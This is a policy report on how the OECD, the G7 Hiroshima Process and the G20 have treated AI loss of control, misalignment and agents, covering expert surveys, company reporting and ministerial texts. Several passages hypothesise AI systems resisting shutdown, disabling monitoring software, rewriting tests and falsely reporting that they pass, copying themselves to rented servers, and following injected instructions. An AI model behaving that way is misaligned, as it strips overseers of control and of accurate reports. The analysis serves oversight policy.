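Its weakness was in how the staff used the answers. To build scenarios of good and bad futures, they took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those in the top half for actionability. Suppose members gave one risk 9 for importance and 3 for actionability, and another 8 and 7. The second would probably go into the scenarios and the first would not, although members considered the first more important. This favours problems that governments already know how to handle. The risk of a system evading its operators could easily be left out, because nobody has a proven method of stopping such a system.

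Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant a problem was difficult, not that it was a low priority, and the staff agreed. Even so, the six bad futures the staff drew from the first results were a lack of rules for high-risk models, a lack of technical safety tools, malicious use, international competition that lowers safety standards, benefits that go to a few, and harmful concentrations of power. The first two could lead to loss of control, but loss of control is not itself one of the six.

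Some members had the opposite worry, that the survey exaggerated the importance of safety. They argued that people give familiar ideas high scores, and that "AI safety" was easier to grasp than less familiar changes to society.

### The most important risk and the least

*The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook*, reports that respondents rated loss of control as both one of the most important risks of AI and one of the least important. They also ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI systems with human values among the most important potential risks.

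The first result helps explain why loss of control has so often disappeared from official lists. As in the Forum's rankings, the average hides the split. If half the members rate a risk's importance at 9 and half rate it at 2, the average is 5.5. That is below 6, the score the OECD defined as "an important issue", and well below the average for a risk that everyone rates at 7.

The same experts largely agreed about alignment, probably because misalignment covers much more than loss of control. Someone who thinks runaway machines are science fiction may still worry about recruitment software that learns to prefer men, and can call this a failure of alignment. To rate loss of control highly, the same person would have to believe that a system might one day do the wrong thing and that people would not be able to stop it.

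The chapter explains this second step with an argument the OECD attributed to Russell. AI systems may develop subgoals, intermediate aims that help them achieve the goal people gave them. Being switched off would prevent a system from achieving its goal, so it might resist. The OECD also gave the reply, citing Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, that concern about misalignment is premature because such scenarios probably require AGI, which is hypothetical and may be extremely hard to build.

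The OECD reasonably printed both sides, but it tied the risk too closely to AGI. Anyone who doubts that AGI is coming can then dismiss concerns about control. Participants in the 2022 workshop had said that narrow systems already showed small versions of these problems. "Bounded" loss of control, Stix and colleagues' category for cases that cause great damage but can be contained, doesn't require a machine that can do everything a person can.

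Some of the chapter's other wording is very close to the workshop summary. In 2022 the experts concluded that "technologists and policymakers alike" did not understand how deep learning systems function, and so could not make them reliable by traditional methods. The 2024 chapter uses the same phrase, but says they "do not fully understand" such systems. A closed discussion among 11 outside experts therefore probably supplied language for a flagship OECD publication. However, the chapter's discussion of human control does not mention the experts' agreement about existential risk.

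### Ten priority risks

On 14 November 2024 the OECD published the group's main product, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. By then the staff had reduced the list to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and they picked out ten priorities of each kind.

Misalignment was among the ten risks, and loss of control was not. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a post on the organisation's AI blog, sets out the full list:

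1. Sophisticated cyber threats
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Competitive races that put speed before safety
4. Misaligned objectives
5. Excessive concentration of power
6. Accidents and disasters in critical systems
7. Invasive surveillance
8. Governments unable to keep up with the technology
9. Systems that nobody can explain or hold to account
10. Greater inequality

DataGuidance, a legal information service, described the fourth risk as unexpected harms from the "misalignment of AI with human stakeholders' preferences". The OECD's blog post gives the example of software that reviews job applications and learns to repeat past discrimination. It then mentions that misalignment could do more harm as AI becomes more autonomous, "including possible catastrophic consequences". This is the description's only hint of Russell's concern, and a reader might well think the fourth risk is mainly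 about fair hiring.

Even so, the list suggests that the OECD did not see AI only as an economic matter. The organisation had worked on the automation of jobs for almost a decade, yet when it asked a broad group of experts what to worry about, the resulting ten risks included misaligned objectives but not mass unemployment. Unemployment comes up instead under the policy priorities, where the paper recommended retraining and asked governments to think more about advanced AI that displaces labour on a large scale.

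In the abstract, the OECD named only five of the ten risks as examples: cyberattacks, manipulation, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and inequality. An official who read only the abstract would not have learned that misalignment was on the list.

The ten policy priorities are sensible and general. They include clarifying who is liable when AI causes harm, prohibiting some uses, requiring companies to disclose how they built and tested their models, and funding safety research, such as work on alignment. As the blog post describes them, none is about being able to stop a system that misbehaves. Governments had already agreed that this was valuable when they revised the Recommendation in May.

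### From AGI to capabilities

By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and had to choose its next subjects. According to the OECD's summary of that month's meeting, the co-chairs and staff suggested two subjects directly related to control. One was the likely development of more autonomous agents based on language models. The other was the debate over loss of control, with the group explaining each side to policymakers.

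Members disagreed about AGI again. Several wanted a separate programme on what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 and how people could keep control of it. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one complained that big technology companies often drove the discussion because it helped them raise money. Another member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which AI improves dramatically in a few abilities but keeps familiar faults, such as inventing facts.

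One of the more practical ideas came from a member who asked whether companies that rent out computing power could suspend an account when they noticed signs of danger, as a bank can after a suspicious card payment, until someone had checked it. This would be useful against an agent that had copied itself to rented servers, because the owner of the servers could cut it off even if the developer couldn't.

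The group met again on the day the OECD published the ten risks. The OECD (2025) recorded three proposals for the following year: a study of agentic AI, a review of "red lines" in high-risk industries, and work on designing AI to be safe from the start. The list did not include the dispute over loss of control. Members agreed that agents were a relevant topic, but the discussion settled on two kinds of scenario, one about how AI capabilities might develop and one about AI's effects on sectors such as healthcare and education.

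According to *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, published by attendee Daniel Faggella's company, Emerj, some participants were concerned about losing control of advanced AI, but the majority "were hesitant to prioritize this as a near-term focus". The OECD's summary has no such statement. Emerj's account is one participant's impression, and the meeting's rules prevented him from naming anyone, but it is consistent with the divided survey result and the choice of projects.

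Studying capabilities let people who disagreed about AGI work together, since believers and sceptics could both ask when AI would be able to run a long software project and what evidence would show it. The OECD's education directorate was already comparing AI with human abilities in 2022. In 2024 the foresight unit worked with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to estimate the probability of future benefits and risks. It planned to compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events who need not know much about AI. The capability scenarios that members wanted would rigorously define possible future abilities and gather the evidence on "if, when, and how" they might emerge.

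This work could give governments the early notice they lacked in 2022, but an agent's ability to do a task is different from its tendency to stay under control. Two agents could each complete a two-day programming job and get the same score on a test of programming ability, even if one stops when its operator tells it to and the other disables the software that monitors it. Assessing control would require testing how each agent behaves when instructions conflict with its goal.

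Risk thresholds could connect the two. A threshold is a level of capability, estimated risk or computing power above which stricter rules apply. A government could, for example, require developers to prove that they can shut down any model that passes it. The OECD asked 166 members of its expert network about thresholds in 2024 and received 45 responses to a public consultation. Participants wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and did not want companies or governments to set them alone. They also warned that reliable methods for estimating risks and assessing models did not yet exist. They disagreed about what should happen when a model passes a threshold, which is the most important question for control.

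### Agents in 25 organisations

The OECD then turned to AI agents, starting with definitions. Its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compared existing descriptions of AI agents and agentic AI and related them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. A separate Expert Group on Agentic AI developed the paper, according to the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* lists 16 countries whose delegations commented on it, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Brazil.

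The paper distinguishes between "AI agents" and "agentic AI", terms the industry often uses interchangeably. In the OECD's later work, "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little human oversight. Regulators need precise definitions to specify which systems a rule for agents covers, but the definitions don't show how dangerous those systems are.

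The next paper, *Agentic AI in organisations*, appeared on 16 September 2026. Two of its four authors came from an expert centre in Tokyo that supports the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that joined forces with the OECD in 2024. The other two were OECD staff, one of whom, Luis Aranda, had attended the October 2022 workshop. The researchers approached 74 organisations, and 25 agreed to interviews, according to PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

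The main finding is that none of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, a blog post about the paper, explains that organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks where they could check the result and mistakes were limited or reversible. Many used checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval, commonly before actions that nobody can undo, such as paying money or deleting data.

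A town's planning office, for example, might let an agent read each application, look for missing documents and draft a reply, but have an official approve the reply before the agent sends it. This slows the office somewhat, but if the agent has misread the application, the official can correct the draft before it does any harm.

Interviewees also described several unsolved problems. Organisations lacked good tools for evaluating agents. They worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent that reads it follows them. They were unsure who would be responsible if something went wrong when agents from different organisations worked together. Collosa's Spanish article on the paper, *Retos y primeras lecciones del uso de IA agéntica en las organizaciones* (2026), likewise described the paper's main subjects as security, reliability,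 autonomy and human supervision.

The evidence for the finding about autonomy is limited. About a third of the organisations approached took part, and those with the most careless practices had the most reason to decline. Nine of the 25 were Japanese. The finding is based on interviews rather than measurements of what the agents did. "Unrestricted" is also an extreme word. An organisation could let an agent spend up to $50,000 a day without approval and still truthfully report that its autonomy was restricted.

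The sample is also small. If one organisation in ten gave its agents unrestricted autonomy, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 7 percent of the time (0.9^25), and this sample was not random. The OECD fairly described the paper as an "illustrative snapshot". It is good evidence of how some careful organisations manage agents, but it does little to establish how common such care is.

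### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the experts asked whether developers could build agents that reliably did what people wanted, and whether building them would give a few companies too much power. By 2026, OECD researchers were mainly asking where organisations used agents, when a person should approve the agents' actions and who was responsible for mistakes. They were treating agents as part of everyday office management, although the foresight unit had earlier listed them as a possible danger.

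Some of this change was good. In 2022 there were hardly any working agents to study, and by 2026 thousands of managers needed to know how to supervise one. Limiting agents to reversible tasks is also a real form of control that doesn't require solving the alignment problem first. It handles what Stix and colleagues called "deviation", the failures that people can contain fairly easily.

But a checkpoint protects people only if the agent stops there and gives the reviewer accurate information. An agent that rewrote its tests could submit the software for approval and report that every test had passed. The reviewer might catch this at first but miss it later. Participants in the 2022 workshop had warned that people tend to trust a system's recommendations despite its flaws.

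Most organisations that use agents did not train the underlying models. They can limit an agent's permissions, but they can't find out during an ordinary deployment whether the model would evade its developer if it had the chance. The researchers also interviewed frontier developers, which do train such models, but interviews about deployment can't replace tests by outsiders.

Governments also have an interest because they use agents themselves. The OECD's September 2026 post *Governing with agentic AI* discusses how governments can keep AI safe, secure and trustworthy when machines act on their behalf. A ministry that relies on agents to process benefits has a practical reason to care about shutdown, since it would have to keep paying people while the agents were off.

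### Who stood behind each text

These documents all appear under the OECD's name, but their authority varies widely. Governments adopted the Recommendation. The OECD classed the report on ten priority risks as a policy paper, and the two studies of agents as working papers. The meeting summaries record what invited experts thought. The blog posts on the ten risks and on the 25 organisations both carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and may not reflect the official views of the OECD, GPAI or their members. The remark about "possible catastrophic consequences" comes from one of these posts, so it would be wrong to quote it as the position of the OECD's 38 member governments.

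| Date | Text | Whose views | Treatment of control or agents | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Workshop summary | Invited experts | Agents, misalignment and existential risk | Mention, within an existing workstream on existential risks |
| 2023 | Expert Group's concept note | OECD staff | Alignment, and planning for AGI | Workstream |
| 2024 | *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter | OECD | Both sides of the argument over loss of control | Mention, drawing on the workstream |
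| May 2024 | Revised Recommendation | Governments | Override, repair and safe decommissioning | Agreed text |
| November 2024 | Ten priority risks | OECD, informed by experts | Misalignment, but not loss of control by name | Workstream |
| February 2026 | Definitions of agents | Working paper | What counts as an agent | Workstream on agents |
| September 2026 | Interviews with 25 organisations | Working paper | Limits on autonomy, and human approval | Workstream on agents |

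The OECD therefore had a staffed programme on existential risk before ChatGPT was released, and an agreed text on stopping AI systems less than two years later. It moved much faster than the Forum, which first published Russell's warning in 2015 and began its AI Governance Alliance in 2023. The OECD's later work on agents has not produced another agreed text.

The last step, a mechanism, has been the slowest. The OECD runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in news reports, and experts at the 2022 workshop praised its plans to track incidents as a source of evidence about future risks. News reports are a reasonable way to count deepfakes or driverless car accidents, but a bad way to learn that an agent inside a laboratory has ignored an order to stop, because journalists may never hear about it. To learn of such cases, the OECD depends on what companies choose to disclose. In *Governing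 agentic AI*, it has begun to publish findings from companies' answers about agents.

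## Company reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process

Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme, at the G7's request, in which organisations answer standard questions about how they manage the risks of their AI systems. The OECD publishes the answers. The scheme is the closest thing the OECD has to a mechanism aimed at the companies that build the most capable systems.

### A code of conduct in five months

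Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and the group's leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima that May, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In a statement on 30 October, the G7 (2023) welcomed a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Among the members, the EU was furthest ahead with binding rules, while Japan and the United States took a more hands-off approach, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. A voluntary code was probably the most that all the members could accept in five months.

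The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and protect their models from theft. They should also label AI-generated content, pay for safety research, and work on problems such as climate change. Governments offered the code as interim guidance while they developed "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

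Under the action on testing, the G7 listed risks to which developers should devote attention "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to develop
- cyberattacks
- threats to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
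- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity

Unemployment, the economic bodies' main concern about AI for most of the previous decade, is not on the list. The G7's finance and labour ministers might have written a different list, but digital ministers ran this process.

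### "Self-replicating" models

The code comes closest to addressing loss of control in its item on copying, which covers the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The G7 did not explain why either ability would be dangerous. Copies can keep running after a developer switches off the original, and a model that trains another could pass on its faults to a system that nobody has tested.

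Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* put too much weight on one line when it described the code's warnings about copying and weapons as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without endangering humanity, and a developer could satisfy the G7 by running a test and writing up the result. Still, seven governments and the EU had agreed that developers should check whether AI can copy itself, six months before ministers added the paragraph on overriding and decommissioning AI to the OECD Recommendation.

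The Hiroshima Process code of conduct does not mention misalignment, loss of control or switching a system off. Under its action on incidents, developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The OECD uses "AI actors" to mean people and organisations, so this covers a customer who tricks a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions. It doesn't clearly cover a model that disables its own monitoring software, though a developer could report that under "unintended capabilities", which the same passage mentions.

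### Why the OECD runs the reporting

In the code, the G7 promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" in consultation with the OECD and others. The G7 has no permanent staff and its chair was about to pass to Italy, so it could hardly do this work itself. The OECD had a team working on AI, and the code built on the OECD's principles.

According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), G7 members asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, following a commitment ministers made at Trento in March 2024. The OECD helped draft a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and campaigners, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested it that summer.

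Leading AI developers had informed the design, as Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) noted. (Business at OECD represents companies at the organisation, as TUAC represents unions.) The OECD needed their help to write questions that companies could answer, but it also meant that the companies under observation helped to decide what the observers would ask. Even so, many of the helpers stayed away. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that advised on the framework, and fewer than half of them had filed a report by late 2025, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review for two American research organisations. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

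### How an organisation files a report

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules, and they work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation confirms that it is eligible. It must be in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD Recommendation. China has done none of these, so Chinese developers can't take part.
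2. It fills in an online questionnaire with seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD estimated that this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information.
3. It attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true.
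5. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under a "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that it follows the code.
6. The organisation files a new report within 12 months.

The OECD can ask organisations for further information, which it does not publish. It can also penalise an organisation by removing it from the brand page for missing the yearly deadline, giving inaccurate information or acting in ways that contradict its report. But OECD staff don't verify the answers, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or an employee, would usually have to discover any inaccuracy.

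### From the first round to version 2.0

The first reports appeared in April 2025. They had some value as a public record but were very uneven. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Few reports gave error rates or test scores, and most did not make clear which practices already existed and which the organisations were only planning.

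This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" Asked whether it used incident reports to help identify risks, Anthropic answered "Yes". In another answer, it referred readers to its Transparency Hub. A linked page can hold much better information than a questionnaire, but the company can change the page later, so a reader in 2027 may not see what the company had disclosed in 2025. Bogen and colleagues observed that the companies under the most public scrutiny had the resources to answer in detail but might give less detail because of that scrutiny.

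Participants wanted simpler forms, separate questions for different kinds of organisation and regular updates to cover new risks such as agents, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. The OECD (2026) met many of these requests in version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026.

| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| Reports | 25 during 2025 | 31 from June to September 2026, and four more by the end of November |
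| Questions | 39, with free-text answers | Several combine tick-boxes with free text |
| Roles | The same questions for everyone | Model developers, application developers and deployers concentrate on different questions |
| Agents | Participants asked for later versions to cover them | Direct questions about risks and controls |
| Checks on whether answers are true | None | None |

The tick-boxes are an improvement because a reader can now count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that the free text is meant to show how the organisations carry it out.

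Participation has grown, but mostly among organisations far from the frontier of AI. The OECD lists reports from a South Korean preparatory school and from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Nine of the 31 reports from June to September came from France, which had supplied none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so a host government's encouragement seems to matter a lot. The OECD lists no reports from Britain or Italy in either year, although both belong to the G7 and Italy chaired it during the trial.

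### What companies reported about agents

On 1 December 2026 two OECD staff members published findings on AI agents from the 31 reports, in a blog post that gives their own views, not the OECD's. Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some run a handful for internal research, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases.

| Reported practice | Organisations, out of 26 |
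|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| Agents covered in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Assessment of the whole system, not only the model | 8 |

The last row is probably the most important for control. Suppose a company uses one model for two agents, one that can read a calendar and suggest meeting times, and another that can read the company's email, run code and pay invoices. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both, although a mistake by the second could do far more damage. An assessment of the whole system also covers an agent's tools, its data and memory, the systems it connects to and the work it does. One of the firms that reported doing this has fewer than ten employees, so the practice doesn't require a large safety department. According to the OECD, the firm examines what each tool "could do without human action".

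Only eight of 26 organisations reported such assessments, which is low for a group of volunteers. The true number could be higher, since some organisations may have left assessments out of their reports, or lower, since nobody checked. The count also treats every organisation alike, although eight that included all the frontier developers would be fairly reassuring in a way that eight made up mostly of small consultancies would not. These figures at least cover specific practices, whereas the OECD's interviews with 25 organisations, published in September, found only that none reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy.

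### Misalignment and switching systems off

The framework's seven themes do not include misalignment or the ability to stop a system. A company can discuss both under risk management or safety research, but the structure doesn't direct it to do so.

The OECD's ten main findings from the first round do not mention either subject. The closest remark is that a "small number of organisations" were exploring security concerns related to artificial general intelligence. Developers of highly capable models also reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD's examples of the safety research that organisations were funding were cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness. Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications and IT services companies, a large part of the first group, had little to report about the risks of frontier models, presumably because they don't train any.

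Companies show the same pattern in their other documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each acknowledged. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. The sample left out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded, so it probably understates how much frontier companies discuss misalignment.

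Some of those companies do publish a lot about misalignment, but outside their Hiroshima reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models scheme or pursue the wrong goals. An official would learn more about such tests from the documents that companies publish with each new model than from their answers to the OECD. The reports are also yearly, so a developer that releases three models in a year need only file one, and may describe the company in general rather than any of the three models.

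Asking developers for test results would help. The G7 has already named self-copying as a risk, so the OECD could ask developers whether they have tested for it, on which models, and what happened, and ask the same about shutdown. A company could still refuse or mislead, but a false statement about a particular test is riskier than a vague one about "robust processes", because an employee or an outside tester could contradict it.

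### The missing developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2025 (OECD, 2025). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again in 2026, and apparently Google did too. This is a good result for a voluntary scheme.

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have never reported. Neither has Mistral AI, the leading French developer, although it was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version. Amazon made the same pledge, but at the end of November its only report was 13 months old, past the OECD's deadline. Fewer than half of the organisations that made the pledge had reported by then. The rest may still do so, since reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will count towards the OECD's next full analysis.

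Meta and xAI did not report under the OECD scheme, but the Future of Life Institute noted that both had published or updated their own safety frameworks. It complained that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The OECD scheme's basic weakness is that Meta and xAI lose little by staying out of it.

### How much the reports are worth

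Saeri and colleagues described the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", and the OECD's rules confirm all three points. The OECD argues that the reports are still useful because they spread good practice and build trust. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, its Deputy Secretary-General, Yasushi Masaki, said that openness about security and accountability would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries". Governments reasoned the same way in the 2019 Recommendation, valuing trust largely because it would help AI spread. This reasoning gives companies much more reason to publish reassuring answers than worrying ones.

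Participants have also reported that filling in the form helped their own organisations, because it made technical, legal and executive staff talk to one another and decide who was responsible for what.

 A small company may first ask who can switch off its agents when somebody there has a form to complete.

Paula Goldman of Salesforce, which has reported in both rounds, made the business case for reporting in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Goldman argued that countries were writing conflicting rules and that companies needed a common language for explaining what they do, and listed the "potential erosion of meaningful human control" among the problems that agents bring. A common language is most useful to customers and regulators if they can compare companies, but first-round participants strongly objected to any ranking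 of their reports, saying it would put honest companies at a disadvantage. Their objection is reasonable, since a company that admits to a failed test would look worse than one that never ran it, but without comparison a careful company gains little over a careless one.

Voluntary reporting can lead to stronger standards. Saeri and colleagues pointed to climate change, where companies began with inconsistent voluntary reports, a task force recommended a common format in 2017, and international standard-setters later built on it. When Britain made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers. That is encouraging for the OECD, but the cut followed a legal requirement, and a tonne of carbon dioxide is much easier to measure than the chance that an AI agent will evade its operator.

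The EU already has binding rules that overlap with Hiroshima reporting. The French AI safety centre CeSIA found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that EU rules also cover, and that 58 percent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match the EU requirements at least partly. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, which describes this work, stresses that the Hiroshima reports are public, so researchers and customers can read them. A regulator, however, can ask about a particular event. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. At that time, OECD staff were still counting how many organisations had reported a way of identifying such risks.

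## The G20: from a new industrial revolution to a proposed compact on human control

Chinese AI companies cannot report under the Hiroshima scheme, because China belongs to none of the groups that make an organisation eligible. The G20 includes both China and the United States, whose companies lead the development of AI. Its leaders have issued texts on AI since 2016, mostly about growth, skills and development. In the second half of 2026, the United States, which held the presidency, asked the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Britain, which takes over for 2027, proposed an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI.

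### Hangzhou and Osaka

China chaired the G20 in 2016. At the Hangzhou summit that September, eight months after the Davos meeting on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", leaders endorsed an action plan for the "new industrial revolution". The plan listed AI with big data, cloud computing, robotics, 3D printing, nanotechnology and biotechnology, much as Schwab's book had. Leaders promised to help small firms benefit. They saw the danger as one to jobs, and promised to address "employment and workforce skill challenges".

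The G20 produced its first principles on AI in 2019, under Japan's presidency. Trade and digital ministers met at Tsukuba in early June, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. They declared that the G20 "supports" the OECD's five principles for those who build and run AI systems, and "takes note" of its five recommendations to governments. In diplomatic language, this meant that the ministers acknowledged the recommendations to governments without promising to follow them. They named changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethics and new digital divides as challenges.

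At Osaka later that month, leaders welcomed these "non-binding" principles and promised a "human-centered approach". Like the OECD, they said they wanted to build public trust in AI and realise its full potential. Through the principles, China accepted a general commitment to robust and safe AI, although it has never adhered to the OECD Recommendation. But these were the 2019 principles, written five years before the OECD added its paragraph on overriding and decommissioning systems.

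### New Delhi, Rio de Janeiro and Johannesburg

In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, G20 leaders meeting in New Delhi gave AI its own heading in their declaration. They listed about a dozen issues that governments must address, including human rights, fairness, safety, bias, privacy and "appropriate human oversight". They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and more discussion of international governance.

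In these years, the leaders came closest to the subject of control when they mentioned "human oversight." The phrase covers both a loan officer reviewing an algorithm's decision and an engineer trying to stop an AI agent that is copying itself, and the first is much easier to arrange. The leaders didn't explain which they meant or who should do the overseeing. Two months later, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, some of the same governments openly discussed whether people could lose control of AI.

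Brazil, the next host, shifted the discussion towards inequality. The digital ministers of the G20 (2024) met in Maceió to discuss digital subjects, including AI for "inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction". In Rio de Janeiro that November, leaders repeated the New Delhi phrase on human oversight. They added risks related to digital divides between and within countries, and to the rights and well-being of workers.

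South Africa continued this approach in 2025 with a task force on AI, data and sustainable development. The G20's *Chair’s Statement* (2025) from its September meeting in Cape Town spoke of "optimising the benefits of AI, whilst mitigating risks", and called for all nations to have a meaningful part in shaping AI. The finance ministers and central bankers, who meet separately, approached AI through economics. According to the *Chair’s Summary* (2025) of their October G20 meeting, they considered a note on what AI might do for productivity and growth as populations age and people migrate. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described the Johannesburg leaders' declaration in November as linking AI to development and digital equity. The United States boycotted that summit, and the others adopted the declaration without it.

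Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to the 2024 Rio summit and found no language of competition, race or rivalry where they dealt with governing AI. He took this as a sign that the G20 had quietly built cooperation while commentators described an American race with China. This finding is useful because Ulnicane and colleagues had found that a "global race" was one of the common frames in AI policy. But American and Chinese negotiators both had to accept every one of these texts, and neither would sign a statement that described its own country as the other's rival, so the wording may show only what diplomats avoid in joint statements. Turobov also found that the G20 had left questions of economic power largely unexamined, so it had done little with the OECD experts' 2022 warning about a few dominant companies.

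### How a host shapes the text

Since the chair changes every year, so does the company AI keeps. It appeared with industrial policy under China, with trade and data under Japan, and with inequality under Brazil. A leaders' declaration usually comes about in four steps:

1. The host picks the themes and decides which ministers will meet.
2. Finance ministers and central bankers negotiate one set of texts, and ministers for subjects such as labour and the digital economy negotiate others.
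3. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, draft the declaration over several months, and any member can refuse a sentence.
4. The leaders adopt the declaration at the summit. If a group of ministers or leaders can't agree, the host can publish a chair's statement in its own name.

Strong wording tends to disappear in step three. Suppose a draft reads, "We will create a body to test the most capable AI systems before release." One government won't pay for a new body, another won't let foreigners examine its companies' models, and a third mainly wants help training its own engineers. By the final night, the sentence may have become "We encourage voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI and the sharing of skills," without anyone having to argue that testing is a bad idea.

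A host can also narrow the text before the other members start work on it. The American presidency described its mission as "driving economic growth and prosperity to produce results", and its first theme was the removal of regulatory burdens, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. Two delegates told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that at the sherpas' June meeting in Washington the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". The delegates spoke anonymously and at least one was plainly annoyed with the hosts, but their account fits Washington's public agenda.

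### Chapel Hill: "consumers will determine"

The innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to establish new institutions for governing AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, hosted the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk joined by video.

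The ministers adopted a six-part consensus statement on innovation policy, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains (G20, 2026). The statement contains the word "trustworthy" nine times and "safety" once, in a passage on how AI could help trade officials compare countries' "safety, performance, simulation, and testing data". There, "safety" refers to the safety of traded products. "Alignment" also appears once, and refers to alignment between trading partners. The statement does not mention AI agents, human oversight, loss of control or the possibility that a system might pursue the wrong goal. The ministers promised to protect people "from risks" but did not name any.

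The omissions matter more because this was the G20's main statement on AI for the year. The ministers also only "acknowledge" the G20 AI Principles, whereas the G20 leaders in New Delhi had reaffirmed their commitment to them.

The ministers wrote that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Competition works well against models that are slow, expensive or often wrong. It works less well against faults that customers can't see in advance, and it doesn't work at all for a model that has no customers because its developer uses it only internally, for example to write the code of the next model.

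Much of the statement encourages governments to use AI themselves. Ministers want to run pilot projects, measure the results and expand the successful ones. They want to find out which uses bring the greatest benefits. A ministry could also use a pilot to record how often an agent exceeded its instructions or ignored an official who tried to stop it, but the statement doesn't suggest this.

### The Carolina Principles

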